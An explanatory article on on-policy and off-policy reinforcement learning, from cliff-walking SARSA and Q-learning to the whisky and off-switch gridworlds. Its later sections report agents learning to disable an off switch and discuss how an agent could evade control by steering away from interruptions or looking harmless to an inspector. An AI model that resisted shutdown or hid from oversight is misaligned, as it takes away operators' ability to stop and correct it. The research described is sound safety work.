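# Should a learner account for its own future mistakes? On-policy and off-policy learning and safety

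## On-policy and off-policy learning: the terms and the question

On-policy and off-policy learning are two approaches to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by acting and receiving rewards. They differ in how the learner treats the gap between the best action it could take and the action it will actually take. Suppose, for example, that a tired walker comes to a fork shortly before dark. A ledge leads home in ten minutes, and a road in thirty. Someone who places every foot well should take the ledge, but tired people stumble, and the walker knows this. Should the walker choose as if every step will be placed well, or take into account that they might stumble?

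Someone who takes the road is accounting for their own future mistakes. This is often the safe choice, but it wastes twenty minutes if they would not have stumbled.

### The walk in numbers

The terms below follow the standard textbook, Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018). A state is the situation in which the learner has to choose, such as the fork or the narrow middle of the ledge. An action is one of the choices available in that state. After each action, the learner receives a reward, which is a single number that can be negative. The return is the total reward from now until the end of the task.

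In this example, each minute of walking has a reward of −1 and a fall has a reward of −300. The walker reaches the narrow part of the ledge after five minutes, for a reward of −5. There the walker either steps carefully and gets home five minutes later (another −5), or steps carelessly and falls (−300). Taking the road instead has a total reward of −30, and a stumble on it does no harm.

A policy is a rule that gives, for each state, the probability of each action. One policy for the narrow part is to step carefully every time. The tired walker's real policy is to step carefully nine times in ten. The action value, written Q(s,a), is the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following some stated policy. The last four words matter most here, because the value of the same action changes with the policy that comes after it:

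- Ledge, then always careful: −5 − 5 = −10
- Ledge, then careless one time in ten: −5 + 0.9 × (−5) + 0.1 × (−300) = −39.5
- Road, under either policy: −30

The ledge is equally wide in the first two lines. Only the assumption about the walker's later steps differs, and that reverses the choice. Accounting for careless steps doesn't always have this effect. The two routes break even when the walker steps carelessly about 7 times in 100, so someone who does so 2 times in 100 should still take the ledge.

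Many methods also discount later rewards. They multiply a reward that arrives k steps from now by γ^(k − 1), where γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 0, only the next reward counts. A walker with that setting would compare the −5 for reaching the narrow part with the −30 for the road and take the ledge, however clumsy the walker was.

### Behaviour policy and target policy

A learner that always takes the action it currently rates best may never find out that another one is better. It has to try other actions, and some of them will be bad. A common method, called ε-greedy (epsilon-greedy), is to take the best-rated action most of the time and a random one with some small probability ε. Learning can therefore involve two policies. The behaviour policy selects the actions that produce the data. The target policy is the one whose value the learner is estimating or trying to improve.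 Learning is on-policy when the two are the same and off-policy when they differ.

The usual way to learn about careful walking from a record of careless walking is importance sampling, which Sutton and Barto describe. It multiplies each recorded return by the probability of the recorded actions under the target policy, divided by their probability under the behaviour policy. Suppose the tired walker has crossed the ledge many times and wants to know the value of crossing for a perfectly careful walker. Each safe crossing gets the weight 1/0.9. Each fall gets the weight 0/0.1, which is zero, because the careful policy never takes a careless step. Nine returns in ten are −10, and when they are multiplied by 1/0.9 and averaged with the zeros, the result is exactly −10. This is the correct value for a careful walker, but whether it is useful as advice depends on whether the next walker to cross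 will be careful.

The technique works only if the behaviour policy at least occasionally takes every action that the target policy might take. Off-policy estimates also tend to vary more and settle more slowly. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a robotics textbook, describes on-policy methods as simpler and generally more reliable. But an off-policy learner can use data from a human demonstrator or an older control program, and can learn about several policies from one stream of experience.

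### Two questions under one name

The term "on-policy" conflates the question of whose actions supply the data with the question of whose future actions the learner assumes when it estimates the value of a current action.

Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues (2000), in *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, split a learning algorithm into a learning policy and an update rule. The learning policy generates the data by picking the actions, and the update rule turns experience into new value estimates. The assumption about the future is part of the update rule.

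Literatures differ on whether the terms describe the future the learner assumes or the data it learns from. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, uses the first meaning. It defines learning as off-policy when the learner updates its estimate with the value of an action other than the one its policy selected. Work on language models usually uses the second. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sorts training methods by whether the model learns from text it has just produced or from text that came from elsewhere, which includes the model's own older outputs. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026), a paper on training a reasoning model, likewise counts text as on-policy only if the model's current parameters produced it.

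A method can be on-policy in one sense and not in the other. Q-learning can learn entirely from the learner's own fresh attempts, but it values each action as if the best available action will always follow, whereas its on-policy counterpart, SARSA, uses the next action the learner actually chose. A learner can also do the reverse and estimate the value of its own present policy from somebody else's data, if the data are suitably weighted. *The Actor-Advisor* (2019) calls the standard definition unclear for algorithms that keep the acting policy and the value estimate apart, and coins the term "on-actor" for methods that evaluate the learner's own policy, whoever did the acting.

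A third possibility is to assume nothing about the future. In Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, a student model writes text and a stronger teacher model grades each token (a word or piece of a word). The method is on-policy in the data sense, because the student generates the samples. But its discount factor is zero, so each token gets credit only for itself, regardless of any mistakes the student makes later.

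The distinction matters for safety because the two kinds of off-policy learning go wrong differently. One walker studies past crossings, including the falls, but values the ledge as if there will be no more stumbles. Another has only watched a mountain guide and may have seen no falls at all. Changing the update rule would help the first walker, but the second needs different data. Studies of simulated agents on small grids are mostly about the future the learner assumes, while studies of imitation and language model training are mostly about where the data come from.

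### Where the mistakes come from

A slip is an executed action that differs from the one the learner rates best. Some slips are deliberate, because a learner that explores makes random moves, and a random move in the wrong place is harmful. The textbook section *On-Policy Learning* describes a robot near the top of some stairs. The best route may run past the stairs, but a robot that still makes exploratory moves should stay away from them. The section warns that "ignoring what the agent actually does is dangerous" where large penalties are possible.

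The problem has been known since at least John's *When the Best Move Isn't Optimal* (1994). Singh and colleagues credit John, along with Sutton and Barto, with identifying it, and illustrate it with a world of three states and a discount factor of 0.9. For a learner that never explores, going right from the middle state is worth 75.8 and going left 74.9. If half of all moves are exploratory, going left becomes slightly better, at 58.8 to 58.6, because going right leads to a state where one of the possible random moves incurs a large penalty.

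Exploration is also the one source of mistakes that a designer can reduce at will. Singh and colleagues proved that SARSA converges to the optimal policy if exploration fades slowly enough that the learner still tries every action infinitely often. The two ways of valuing actions then come to agree. *On-Policy Learning* draws the practical conclusion that SARSA suits an agent that keeps exploring out in the world, while Q-learning may suit one that learns beforehand and then stops.

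Limited skill doesn't fade in this way. In *ConQUR*, Su, Ooi and colleagues (2020) study a form of it called delusional bias. A learner in a large problem can't store a separate choice for every state, so it relies on an approximation, such as a neural network, which ties its choices in different states together. For example, a walker might have to use one stride all day, on a route where a ledge calls for short steps and a stream further on calls for a long one. Standard Q-learning picks the best action at each next state independently, so it can value the route as though the walker will take short steps on the ledge and a long one at the stream. The walker can't do both, however much it practises the route. Su and colleagues respond by penalising value estimates that conflict with the choices the learner has already assumed elsewhere.

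An agent's actions can also go wrong because of outside interference. Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, consider an adversary that, with some probability, replaces the agent's action with its own. In a second version, the adversary adds a disturbance to the agent's action. A sudden push on a robot would be a physical example, and *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (2022), a survey, adds noisy motors, limited power and motor failure. Researchers in this area often plan for the worst possible interference, which is more pessimistic than averaging over good and bad crossings, as the −39.5 above does.

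Whether a slip counts as the learner's mistake or as part of the environment depends partly on how the action is recorded. Sutton and Barto treat anything the agent cannot change at will as part of the environment, which for a robot usually includes its own motors. Suppose a gust of wind turns a careful step near a ledge into a fall. If the step is recorded as careful, the fall is attributed to the environment, and even a learner that assumes it will choose perfectly from now on will count it. If the step is recorded as careless, the same learner will assume that it never steps that way again, so it won't count the fall.

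Sutton and Barto show that the equivalence is exact for exploration. Suppose an environment is altered so that, with probability ε, it replaces the agent's chosen action with a random one. The best result any policy can achieve there equals the best result in the original environment among policies that must keep that much randomness. A learner that accounts for its own random moves therefore faces the same problem as an agent that always chooses the best action but whose environment sometimes replaces it. If a learner seems reckless because it ignores its mistakes, the remedy may be to change what it treats as part of the environment.

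### Language models as policies

A language model fits these definitions easily. Zhao and colleagues define the state as the prompt plus the text so far, the action as the next token, and the policy as the probability that the model gives to each possible token. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on everything before it. Each chosen token becomes part of the next state, so a wrong step in line two of a calculation is still there when the model writes line three.

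Developers train these models in stages that differ in whose text the model learns from. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of existing text, most of it written by people. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to reproduce example answers to particular requests. People may write these examples, but increasingly other models do. According to the RLHF Book's *Synthetic Data and Modern Post-training Methods*, leading models now need such model-written data to keep up. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers. A person, a program or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

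Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning are therefore off-policy in the data sense, and reinforcement learning on fresh answers is on-policy. Thinking Machines compare the two to ways of learning chess. Imitating a stronger model is like watching a grandmaster, who makes excellent moves but from positions a novice seldom reaches. Reinforcement learning is like playing without a coach. The novice practises from positions that come up in their own games, but learns only who won. The grandmaster example illustrates exposure bias, the mismatch between training on other people's text and then continuing from one's own.

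Reinforcement learning that scores only the finished answer is also on-policy in the other sense. Before the answer is scored, the model writes the rest of it itself, including any mistakes, so an early step gets credit according to how well this particular model tends to continue from it. An ambitious proof strategy that an expert could finish will score badly if the model usually gets the ending wrong. But supervised fine-tuning on an example answer that opens with this strategy teaches the model to open that way, whether or not it can finish the proof.

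## Cliff walking: two update rules and two paths

The standard illustration of the tired walker's problem is a grid with a cliff along one side, Example 6.6 in Sutton and Barto's chapter *Temporal-Difference Learning*. The grid has 4 rows and 12 columns. The learner starts in the bottom left corner and has to reach the bottom right corner, and the ten squares between them are the cliff. The learner can move up, down, left or right. Every move has a reward of −1, except a move into the cliff, which has a reward of −100 and puts the learner back at the start. A fall doesn't end the episode (one complete run from start to goal), so the learner can fall several times before reaching the goal. Later rewards count as much as earlier ones.

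The learner is ε-greedy with ε = 0.1, so it picks a random direction on one move in ten. Nothing else in the grid is random, so once the learner has learned where the cliff is, its own exploration causes every fall.

### The term that differs

SARSA and Q-learning both keep a table with one value for each pair of state and action, and both correct the table after every move. Suppose the learner takes action A in state S, receives reward R and arrives in state S′, where its next action will be A′. The corrections are:

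- SARSA: Q(S,A) ← Q(S,A) + α [R + γ Q(S′,A′) − Q(S,A)]
- Q-learning: Q(S,A) ← Q(S,A) + α [R + γ max Q(S′,a) − Q(S,A)], with the maximum taken over all actions a

The step size α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the old estimate moves towards the target, which is R plus the term with γ. R is the reward the learner has just received, and the term with γ is a guess about all the rewards that come after. For that guess, SARSA uses the value of the action the learner takes next, even if it is random, while Q-learning uses the highest value in the table for the next state. SARSA is named after the five things its rule needs: S, A, R, S′ and A′.

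Suppose a learner's table already holds the correct values for perfect play, and the learner has just moved right along the edge into a square seven moves from the goal. Moving right again is worth −7. Going up or left wastes two moves, so each of those is worth −9. Going down is worth −113, which is −100 for the fall and −13 for the walk from the start to the goal. Q-learning's target for the move into this square is −1 − 7 = −8, whatever the learner does next. SARSA's target is also −8 if the next move is right, but it is −114 if the next move is down, which happens 2.5% of the time. Over many visits, SARSA's target averages −10.75.

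The difference of 2.75 comes from a single square. As SARSA keeps learning, its values for the later squares also fall, which lowers the targets for the earlier ones. The estimates at the start of the edge eventually include the risk of all ten squares.

### What each path costs

The shortest route goes up one row, along the edge and down to the goal, which takes 13 moves. The route along the top row takes 17. On each of the ten edge squares, the learner moves at random with probability 0.1, and a quarter of those moves go down, so the chance of falling is 2.5% per square. The chance of crossing without a fall is 0.975 to the power of 10, or about 78%, so about 22% of crossings end in a fall.

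A learner that falls starts again and may fall again, so it falls about 0.29 times per completed episode. Each fall lowers the return by 100, plus about 6 for the wasted moves. The edge path's average return is therefore about −13 − 0.29 × 106, or −44. The table also includes a path through the row between the edge and the top, which most accounts of the example leave out.

| Path | Moves | Falls per crossing | Cost with 10% random moves | Cost with none |
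|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge | 13 | 22% | 44 | 13 |
| One row further up | 15 | 0.6% | 15.7 | 15 |
| Top row | 17 | under 0.1% | 17 | 17 |

These estimates ignore the start square, which also borders the cliff, and random moves that only waste time. Including both would raise every figure in the fourth column without changing the order.

The edge path is the best for a learner that never moves at random, but by far the worst for one that moves at random 10% of the time. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) makes the general point that the best ε-greedy policy is not usually the optimal policy with random moves added.

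The edge path has a higher expected return than the top-row path only if ε is below about 1.5%. Each percentage point of ε lowers the edge path's expected return by about 2.7, while the top-row path loses 4 to its extra moves. A quarter of random moves go in the best direction by chance, so the break-even rate of actual slips is about 1.1% of moves. Compared with the 15-move path, the break-even rate is about half that.

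### What the learners do

Sutton and Barto plot the reward per episode over 500 episodes. After an early period of learning, Q-learning finds the path along the edge but keeps falling off because some of its moves are random. SARSA finds the longer path through the upper part of the grid and collects more reward per episode. Q-learning collects less even though its values are correct for perfect play, because it doesn't play perfectly. If ε gradually shrinks to zero, both methods end up on the edge path, which is safe once the random moves stop.

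Weatherwax (2005) repeated the experiment with much longer training and found the same two routes, with SARSA walking as far from the cliff as possible and Q-learning as close as possible. By the arithmetic above, SARSA's route is slightly too cautious, since the middle row has a higher expected return at this ε. Noise is probably the reason, because one random step down changes SARSA's target from −8 to −114, and with a large step size a single recent fall can outweigh many safe crossings. Once a fall has lowered the learner's estimate for a row, it seldom goes back to correct it. Klima, Bloembergen and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Temporal Difference Learning for Critical Domains*, did find that SARSA learned different paths at different step sizes on this grid and its results varied widely.

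Expected SARSA removes this source of noise. Instead of the value of the one action that came next, it uses the average value of all possible next actions, weighted by how likely the policy is to take each:

Q(S,A) ← Q(S,A) + α [R + γ Σ π(a|S′) Q(S′,a) − Q(S,A)]

Here π(a|S′) is the probability of action a in state S′. In the example above, the target is −10.75 whether or not the learner slips. In *A Theoretical and Empirical Analysis of Expected Sarsa*, van Seijen, van Hasselt and colleagues (2009) showed that these updates have no variance in a deterministic environment, so the learner can use a step size of 1 and replace the old estimate with the target.

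Their cliff-walking results, which Sutton and Barto reproduce, compare average returns over the first 100 episodes and over 100,000. Expected SARSA did best at every step size. Ordinary SARSA came close in the long run only at a step size of 0.1. At large step sizes its values diverged, so its average return was lower over 100,000 episodes than over the first 100. Q-learning's early routes kept some distance from the cliff because it hadn't yet found the shortest one. As its estimates improved, it moved closer to the edge and its actual returns fell.

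### Is SARSA the safe one?

SARSA gets better returns in this example, but it isn't a safe choice in general, because it learns about the cliff by falling off it. A new table doesn't mark the cliff as dangerous, and the learner receives the −100 only after stepping over the edge. Even a learner that took the top row from its first episode would fall about 13 times in 500 episodes, because a random move to the right from the start square goes into the cliff. These falls do no harm in a simulation, but a robot at the top of a staircase might not survive its first fall, and neither update rule would prevent it. Someone has to supply knowledge of the stairs in advance or keep the robot away from them.

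SARSA's caution is also suited to the slip rate it trained with. *On-Policy Learning* gives values for a small world in which the quickest route from the start goes up, past a dangerous square, and a slower one goes right. With 20% exploration, SARSA values going right at 9.27 and going up at 7.90. With 10% exploration, it prefers up, at 13.95 to 13.04. Q-learning prefers up at any exploration rate, at 23.28 to 19.48. A SARSA learner that trained at 10% and then slipped 20% of the time in use would therefore take the wrong route, as Q-learning would. On the cliff, a SARSA learner that trained with very little exploration would settle on the edge path, and would risk falling if its motors later turned out to be unreliable. The slip rate in these examples is at least constant, but in other worlds one bad choice could make later random moves more frequent.

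If the learner stops making random moves when training ends, Q-learning's path is the right one. The learner reaches the goal in 13 moves and never falls. SARSA's path takes 17 moves, and the extra four only protect against random moves that no longer happen.

In *Exploration Conscious Reinforcement Learning Revisited*, Shani, Efroni and Mannor (2018) study policies that are optimal for a learner with a fixed rate of random moves. They prove that such a cautious policy does at least as well when the rate falls, although it may still do worse than one planned for perfect play. The guarantee holds for ε-greedy exploration but not for all kinds of slip. If the slips are small random disturbances to a continuous action, such as a steering angle, reducing them can make the cautious policy do worse.

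Caution can also stop a learner from doing its task. Shani and colleagues built a version of the cliff in which a narrow passage connects the two halves of the grid. Finding the way through requires a lot of exploration, so they set the exploration rate to 30%. But with that many random moves, the best policy is to stay in the left half, where there are very small rewards, and never go to the goal. They got better results by reducing exploration to 10% in and around the passage, where they knew a random move would do the most damage, and keeping it at 30% elsewhere, though the same change did not help Q-learning.

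Shani and colleagues' experiments with Atari games complicate the argument that Q-learning, which ignores slips, is best once slips are nearly gone. They picked five games in which one wrong move can suddenly end play, trained neural networks with 1% random moves, and tested them with only 0.1%. A version that accounted for its random moves beat a standard variant of Q-learning by 2,686 to 1,720 on *Frostbite* and 12,846 to 9,049 on *River Raid*, though it was slightly behind on *Breakout*, at 392 to 402. The argument for Q-learning assumes that the learner ends up with correct values. A network that is still learning has only rough ones, and if its random moves keep ending the game early, it gets less experience of what comes later. Planning for slips can then lead to better play even after most of the slips have stopped.

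After each move, the standard version of the program stores the action that the game received. With a small change, the best-performing version instead stored the action the network had chosen, even when a random one had replaced it. A fatal random move then counts against the choice it replaced, like the gust of wind on the ledge.

### Building slips into the target

SARSA's value estimates reflect how often the learner slips during training. A designer who expects different slips later can build those into the update target instead. Expected SARSA allows this because it averages the values of the next actions under a policy that need not be the one gathering the data. If that policy always takes the action with the highest estimated value, Expected SARSA becomes Q-learning. The policy could also slip more often than the learner does while exploring.

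Gaskett proposed a pessimistic form of this in 2003, called β-pessimistic Q-learning. Its target mixes the best next action with the worst one. Klima and colleagues use the same mixture for a learner that may lose control of its actions, and write the probability of that as κ (kappa):

target = R + γ [(1 − κ) max Q(S′,a) + κ min Q(S′,a)]

At κ = 0 this is Q-learning. At κ = 1 the learner assumes that the worst will happen at every step. On the edge square from the earlier example, with κ = 0.1, the target is −1 + 0.9 × (−7) + 0.1 × (−113) = −18.6. This is much lower than Expected SARSA's −10.75, even though the learner loses control 10% of the time in both cases, because here every loss of control counts as a fall, whereas a random move goes over the cliff only one time in four. The edge path and the top row are therefore equally good at a κ of only about 0.4%.

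Since the pessimism applies at every step, it adds up quickly over a long task. Gaskett found that with β at 0.5, the learner was about as pessimistic as one that always expects the worst, although it did sometimes reach its goal. On the cliff, a learner with this weight would act as if it had a 99.9% chance of falling somewhere along the ten edge squares.

Klima and colleagues designed their method for failures that are too rare or too damaging to wait for, such as an attack on a power grid. The designer supplies the probability of losing control, so the learner can account for attacks without experiencing any. It still needs an estimate of how bad the worst action is. In their experiments, the learners explored with ε = 0.1 and learned about the cliff from experience.

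To test it, they trained learners for 100,000 episodes without attacks and then ran 50,000 trials in which an attacker sometimes took over and chose the worst action. On the cliff, the new methods did about as well as SARSA and Expected SARSA in parts of the range, which Klima and colleagues attributed to the small number of sensible routes. The benefit was clearer in a larger grid with puddles to avoid, where their version of Q-learning beat the standard methods at every attack rate from 0.1% to 20%. At 0.1%, it found a path as short as standard Q-learning's but further from the puddles. When several routes are equally short, even a very small κ can make the learner choose the safer one.

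One weakness is that someone has to choose κ. Klima and colleagues tested the effect of a wrong choice by training with κ = 0.1 and varying the true attack rate around it. The new methods still beat the standard ones in most cases, though on the cliff they did no better than SARSA. These results are encouraging for moderate errors in κ, but they are weaker evidence about cases where the designer has the wrong kind of failure in mind, such as an attacker who can strike several times in a row.

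*Q-Learning under Finite Model Uncertainty* (2024) offers an alternative for a designer who can't settle on one slip rate. Its learner guards against a finite list of possible models of the environment, which could include cliff worlds with slip rates of 1%, 5% and 10%. Because more slips make this world worse, a learner that prepares for the worst model on the list would in effect plan for 10%. The designer still has to choose the highest rate to include, but doesn't have to decide which rate is right.

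Tessler and colleagues extended the idea from grids to simulated robots that walk, hop and balance. These robots have too many possible movements for a program to look up the worst one in a table, so the researchers trained a second neural network, the adversary, to find it. In most tasks, the robots trained against this adversary coped better with random disturbances. They also tended to do better without disturbances.

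They then tried keeping the adversary in the value estimates but out of the robot's movements during training, which would spare the robot many bad actions. Most of the benefit remained with an adversary that adds a disturbance to each action. With one that takes over completely with some probability, the benefit depended on the robot experiencing the takeovers. Klima and colleagues' learners didn't need that experience on a small grid, but a robot that has never experienced a takeover may have poor value estimates for the positions a takeover would leave it in.

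The choice of probability also mattered here. For a hopping robot, takeovers worked best at a rate of 10% to 15%, and results got worse at higher or lower rates. Tessler and colleagues used 10% for the other tasks, and in the pole-balancing task the robot did worse than one trained with no adversary. One explanation they suggest is that the adversary was too strong for the robot to learn to balance the pole.

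## Whisky and off-switch gridworlds: impaired actions and interruptions

A learner on the cliff makes random moves equally often wherever it is. In other tasks, an early choice can change how reliably the learner acts later. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) describes a set of small test worlds that includes two such tasks. In one, the agent can impair its own movements, and in the other it can disable a switch that people use to stop it. A safe agent would account for the impairment when planning but ignore the chance of an interruption. Standard learning algorithms tend to account for both or for neither.

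### The two worlds

In both worlds, each move gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 50, and an episode lasts at most 100 moves.

In the whisky world, an agent tries to reach a gold coin. A flask of whisky on the direct route gives a reward of 5, but an agent that drinks it makes a random move 90% of the time from then on. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (Gallego, 2026) reports that the route around the flask takes six moves and returns 44. The direct route should be two moves shorter, so an agent that could drink and still walk straight would collect 50 for the coin plus 5 for the whisky, minus 4 for the moves, for a total of 51.

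A drunk agent controls only 10% of its moves. The rest are random, and a quarter of those happen to go in the direction it chose, so it goes that way 32.5% of the time and in each other direction 22.5% of the time. In open space, it gets closer to the gold by about one square every ten moves. Its return is 55 minus the number of moves, so drinking increases its return only if it reaches the gold within ten moves, which it usually won't.

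The off-switch world is a warehouse with a narrow corridor. Half the time, when the agent enters a certain tile in the corridor, an interruption holds it there for the rest of the episode while it keeps receiving −1 per step. A button elsewhere disables the interruption. Gallego puts the direct route at eight moves, for a return of 42, and the route over the button at twelve, for 38. But half the time the direct route ends in an interruption and a return of −100. Its expected return is therefore 0.5 × 42 + 0.5 × (−100) = −29, so an agent that maximises reward will press the button.

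Leike and colleagues want the agent not to press the button, because the interruptions stop it from colliding with warehouse workers. They therefore score it only on episodes without an interruption, where the direct route earns 42 points and the detour to the button earns 38. The agent is not given this score. In the whisky world, by contrast, the agent's reward already favours the behaviour they want.

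### What the agents learned

Leike and colleagues trained two neural network programs, Rainbow and A2C. Rainbow extends Q-learning, and A2C is an on-policy method that adjusts its policy directly. In the off-switch world, A2C learned to press the button, while Rainbow took the direct route.

In the whisky gridworld, Rainbow drank the whisky. Its update values each action as if the agent will always make the best move afterwards, and the best move after drinking is still to head straight for the gold. When Leike and colleagues gave Rainbow the SARSA update, it learned to walk around the flask and got a higher return. They didn't run A2C here because the whisky raises the rate of ε-greedy exploration, which A2C doesn't use.

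Both of Rainbow's results depended on details of the program. Rainbow normally uses multi-step returns, which add up the rewards that actually followed over several moves before assuming perfect play. With three steps, the target for an action is:

R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + γ³ max Q(S₃,a)

S₃ is the state after three moves. If the first move is onto the whisky, the next two are mostly random, and S₃ is probably not much closer to the gold. The target therefore includes part of the loss from being drunk. Leike and colleagues found that the agent quickly learned to avoid the whisky with three-step returns, so they used one-step returns to keep this effect out of the comparison with SARSA. The usual version of Rainbow accounts for some of its own slips, even though people generally class it as off-policy.

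The other detail was which action the program stored. The interruption replaces the agent's move. For example, the agent chooses left, but the mechanism substitutes up, so the agent bumps into a wall and stays where it is. If the program stores "left", the agent learns that moving left from this tile often fails, which gives it a reason to press the button. If the program stores "up", the failure counts against moving up, and moving left keeps its full value. Leike and colleagues had to change Rainbow so that it stored the executed move.

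### Safe interruptibility

The idea of replacing the agent's action comes from *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016). It describes a robot that can sort boxes inside a warehouse, for a reward of 0.6, or carry boxes in from outside, for a reward of 1. It rains half the time, and when it does, someone shuts the robot down and carries it in, and the robot gets a reward of 0. A trip outside then earns 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay inside. Its owners wanted to keep it dry, but their interruptions also changed which task it learns to do.

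Orseau and Armstrong address this problem by treating an interruption as a temporary change to the agent's policy. In a state where someone presses the button, the agent follows a fixed interruption policy, such as standing still, with probability θ (theta). Otherwise it follows its own policy.

"Safely Interruptible Agents" calls an agent's own policy safely interruptible if it approaches the best possible performance in a world without interruptions, even though the agent is interrupted while learning. This must hold for any interruption policy and any choice of states that trigger it, under some schedule in which θ, the probability that a triggered interruption takes effect, rises to 1. Roughly, the agent should learn to act as if nobody will ever interrupt it again.

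The button can't work every time from the start, because the agent still has to explore. If someone always stopped the robot at the warehouse door, it would never learn what carrying boxes is worth. Orseau and Armstrong prove that one sufficient schedule is θ = 1 − c/log t after t steps, where c is a constant between 0 and 1. With c = 1, a button press would still fail about 7% of the time after a million steps, which is a lot for an emergency stop. In *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017) point out that such slow schedules cover the case where an operator tries to interrupt at every step, and that faster ones may work in practice.

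The proofs for Q-learning and SARSA also require bounded rewards, suitably shrinking step sizes and a finite world in which the agent can get from any state to any other. They use the same exploration conditions as Singh and colleagues' proof for SARSA, but the conditions must hold despite the interruptions.

Q-learning meets the definition under these conditions because its target doesn't depend on what the agent does next. Interruptions affect how often the learner encounters each state and action, but not the values it learns for them. SARSA's target depends on the next action the agent takes, so forced actions lower its estimates.

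Orseau and Armstrong use a world with two states and a discount factor of 0.5 to prove that SARSA fails. The agent can stay in the first state and collect 0.9 at every step, for a discounted total of 1.8. Without interruptions, it can collect 1 at every step by a route through the second state, for a total of 2. Interruptions in the second state force an action that earns nothing, and if they succeed at least half the time, this route is worth at most 1.75. So SARSA learns to stay in the first state, where nobody can interrupt it.

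Orseau and Armstrong fix this with a small change to SARSA, which they call Safe SARSA. It draws an action from the agent's own uninterrupted policy and uses that action's value in the target, even if an interruption made the agent do something else. The learner still accounts for its own exploratory moves, but not for other people's interventions. As exploration fades, it converges to the same values as Q-learning.

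They also prove a weaker result for an idealised agent that can learn to act well in any deterministic, computable world. They offer this result as a counterexample to the concern that a superintelligent agent would resist shutdown because shutdown lowers its expected reward. No real computer could run this agent, so the result shows only that great learning ability doesn't by itself rule out safe interruptibility.

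### What the definition does not promise

Safe interruptibility concerns the policy an agent eventually learns and does not limit what the agent does before then. An agent may press the button many times while it explores or its estimates are still poor.

Even in the limit, the agent has no reason to protect the switch. In the off-switch world, Rainbow avoids the button because going there takes four extra moves. If the button were on the shortest route to the goal, an agent that ignored interruptions would walk over it and disable the switch by accident.

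An agent that ignores interruptions won't prepare for them. Orseau and Armstrong give the example of a robot that its operators switch off at 2 a.m. every night. The operators would want it to leave its work in good order beforehand, so it has to expect the interruption. Orseau and Armstrong suggest this may need a completely different solution. They also leave open whether methods that search directly for a good policy can easily be made safely interruptible.

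The definition fails when there are several learners. El Mhamdi and colleagues imagine two self-driving cars on a narrow road, with Adam in front and Bob behind. Adam often takes over and brakes, which slows both cars, but he doesn't dare brake when Bob's car is close. Bob's car can therefore learn to drive too close to Adam's. Making Bob's car ignore its own interruptions wouldn't prevent this, because nobody interrupts it, and Adam's braking is part of the traffic it learns about.

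El Mhamdi and colleagues propose a different definition for such cases. It requires that interruptions allow enough exploration and don't affect how a learner updates its values from a given experience. Learners that see only their own actions can meet this definition if they receive a signal at each interruption and leave the affected experiences out of their training data.

### Intended and executed policies

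Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, put whisky and interruptions into one framework, the modified-action Markov decision process. It adds to the usual description of a task a rule that gives the probability of each executed action, given the state and the agent's policy. They call the intended policy, which the agent has learned, the virtual policy, and the executed policy the empirical policy. A supervisor's override, a worn motor or a flask of whisky can make the two differ.

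Langlois and Everitt compare four objectives that a learning algorithm might pursue:

- **Reward maximisation:** find the intended policy with the highest actual return after all modifications. Evolution strategies, which try out whole policies and favour variations that score well, work this way.
- **Bellman optimality:** value each action as if the best action will always follow, as Q-learning does.
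- **Intended-policy value:** value each action as if the agent's intended actions will follow. Safe SARSA does this.
- **Executed-policy value:** value each action by what will actually follow, modifications included. Ordinary SARSA does this.

If nothing modifies the agent's actions, all four lead to an optimal policy. Otherwise they can lead to different policies. The equations for Bellman optimality and intended-policy value contain no term for modifications, so Langlois and Everitt could prove that the solutions to these equations are the best policies for a world without modifications. This extends Orseau and Armstrong's result from interruptions to modifications in general.

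A learner using executed-policy value accounts for modifications to its later actions, but chooses its current action as if it will go through unchanged. Sometimes no policy satisfies this objective. Langlois and Everitt give an example in which a mechanism replaces an action with a bad one only if the policy chooses the original action with certainty, so that action looks best until the learner commits to it, and then looks bad.

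Langlois and Everitt show that one can't predict how an algorithm responds to modifications from whether it is on-policy or off-policy, the distinction Leike and colleagues had used to explain their results. SARSA with intended actions is on-policy, yet it ends up with the same values as Q-learning, which is off-policy. Evolution strategies and SARSA with executed actions are also on-policy, but they respond to modifications, and in different ways. To predict the behaviour, one has to know whether the objective includes the modifications and at which steps.

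The objectives also differ in how they might lead an agent to evade control. An agent can steer towards states where modifications are less restrictive, for example by disabling an off switch. It can also change its policy to avoid triggering a modification, for example by making a neural network look harmless to an inspector. Reward maximisation gives an agent reason to do both. Executed-policy value rewards only the steering, and the other two objectives reward neither.

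### No algorithm gets both right

Langlois and Everitt tested an algorithm for each objective on versions of both gridworlds. The table shows whether the trained policy headed towards the button or the whisky at its first opportunity.

| Algorithm | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| SARSA with intended actions | No | Yes |
| SARSA with executed actions | Yes | No |
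| Evolution strategy | Yes | No |

The algorithms that avoid the whisky also disable the off-switch, while the others drink the whisky and leave the switch alone. In both worlds, something makes the agent's executed actions worse than its intended ones, and the agent can prevent this by taking a different route. The algorithms have no way to know that people want the agent to avoid the whisky but not to disable the switch.

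Langlois and Everitt did not repeat the original tests exactly. They shrank the whisky world to make learning easier, and because random moves do less harm on a small grid, they made the drunken moves tend to lead away from the gold. On the off-switch grid, individual runs of SARSA with intended actions fluctuated between the two routes, which they attribute to a fixed learning rate. Because of this fluctuation, that entry in the table is less certain than the theory behind it.

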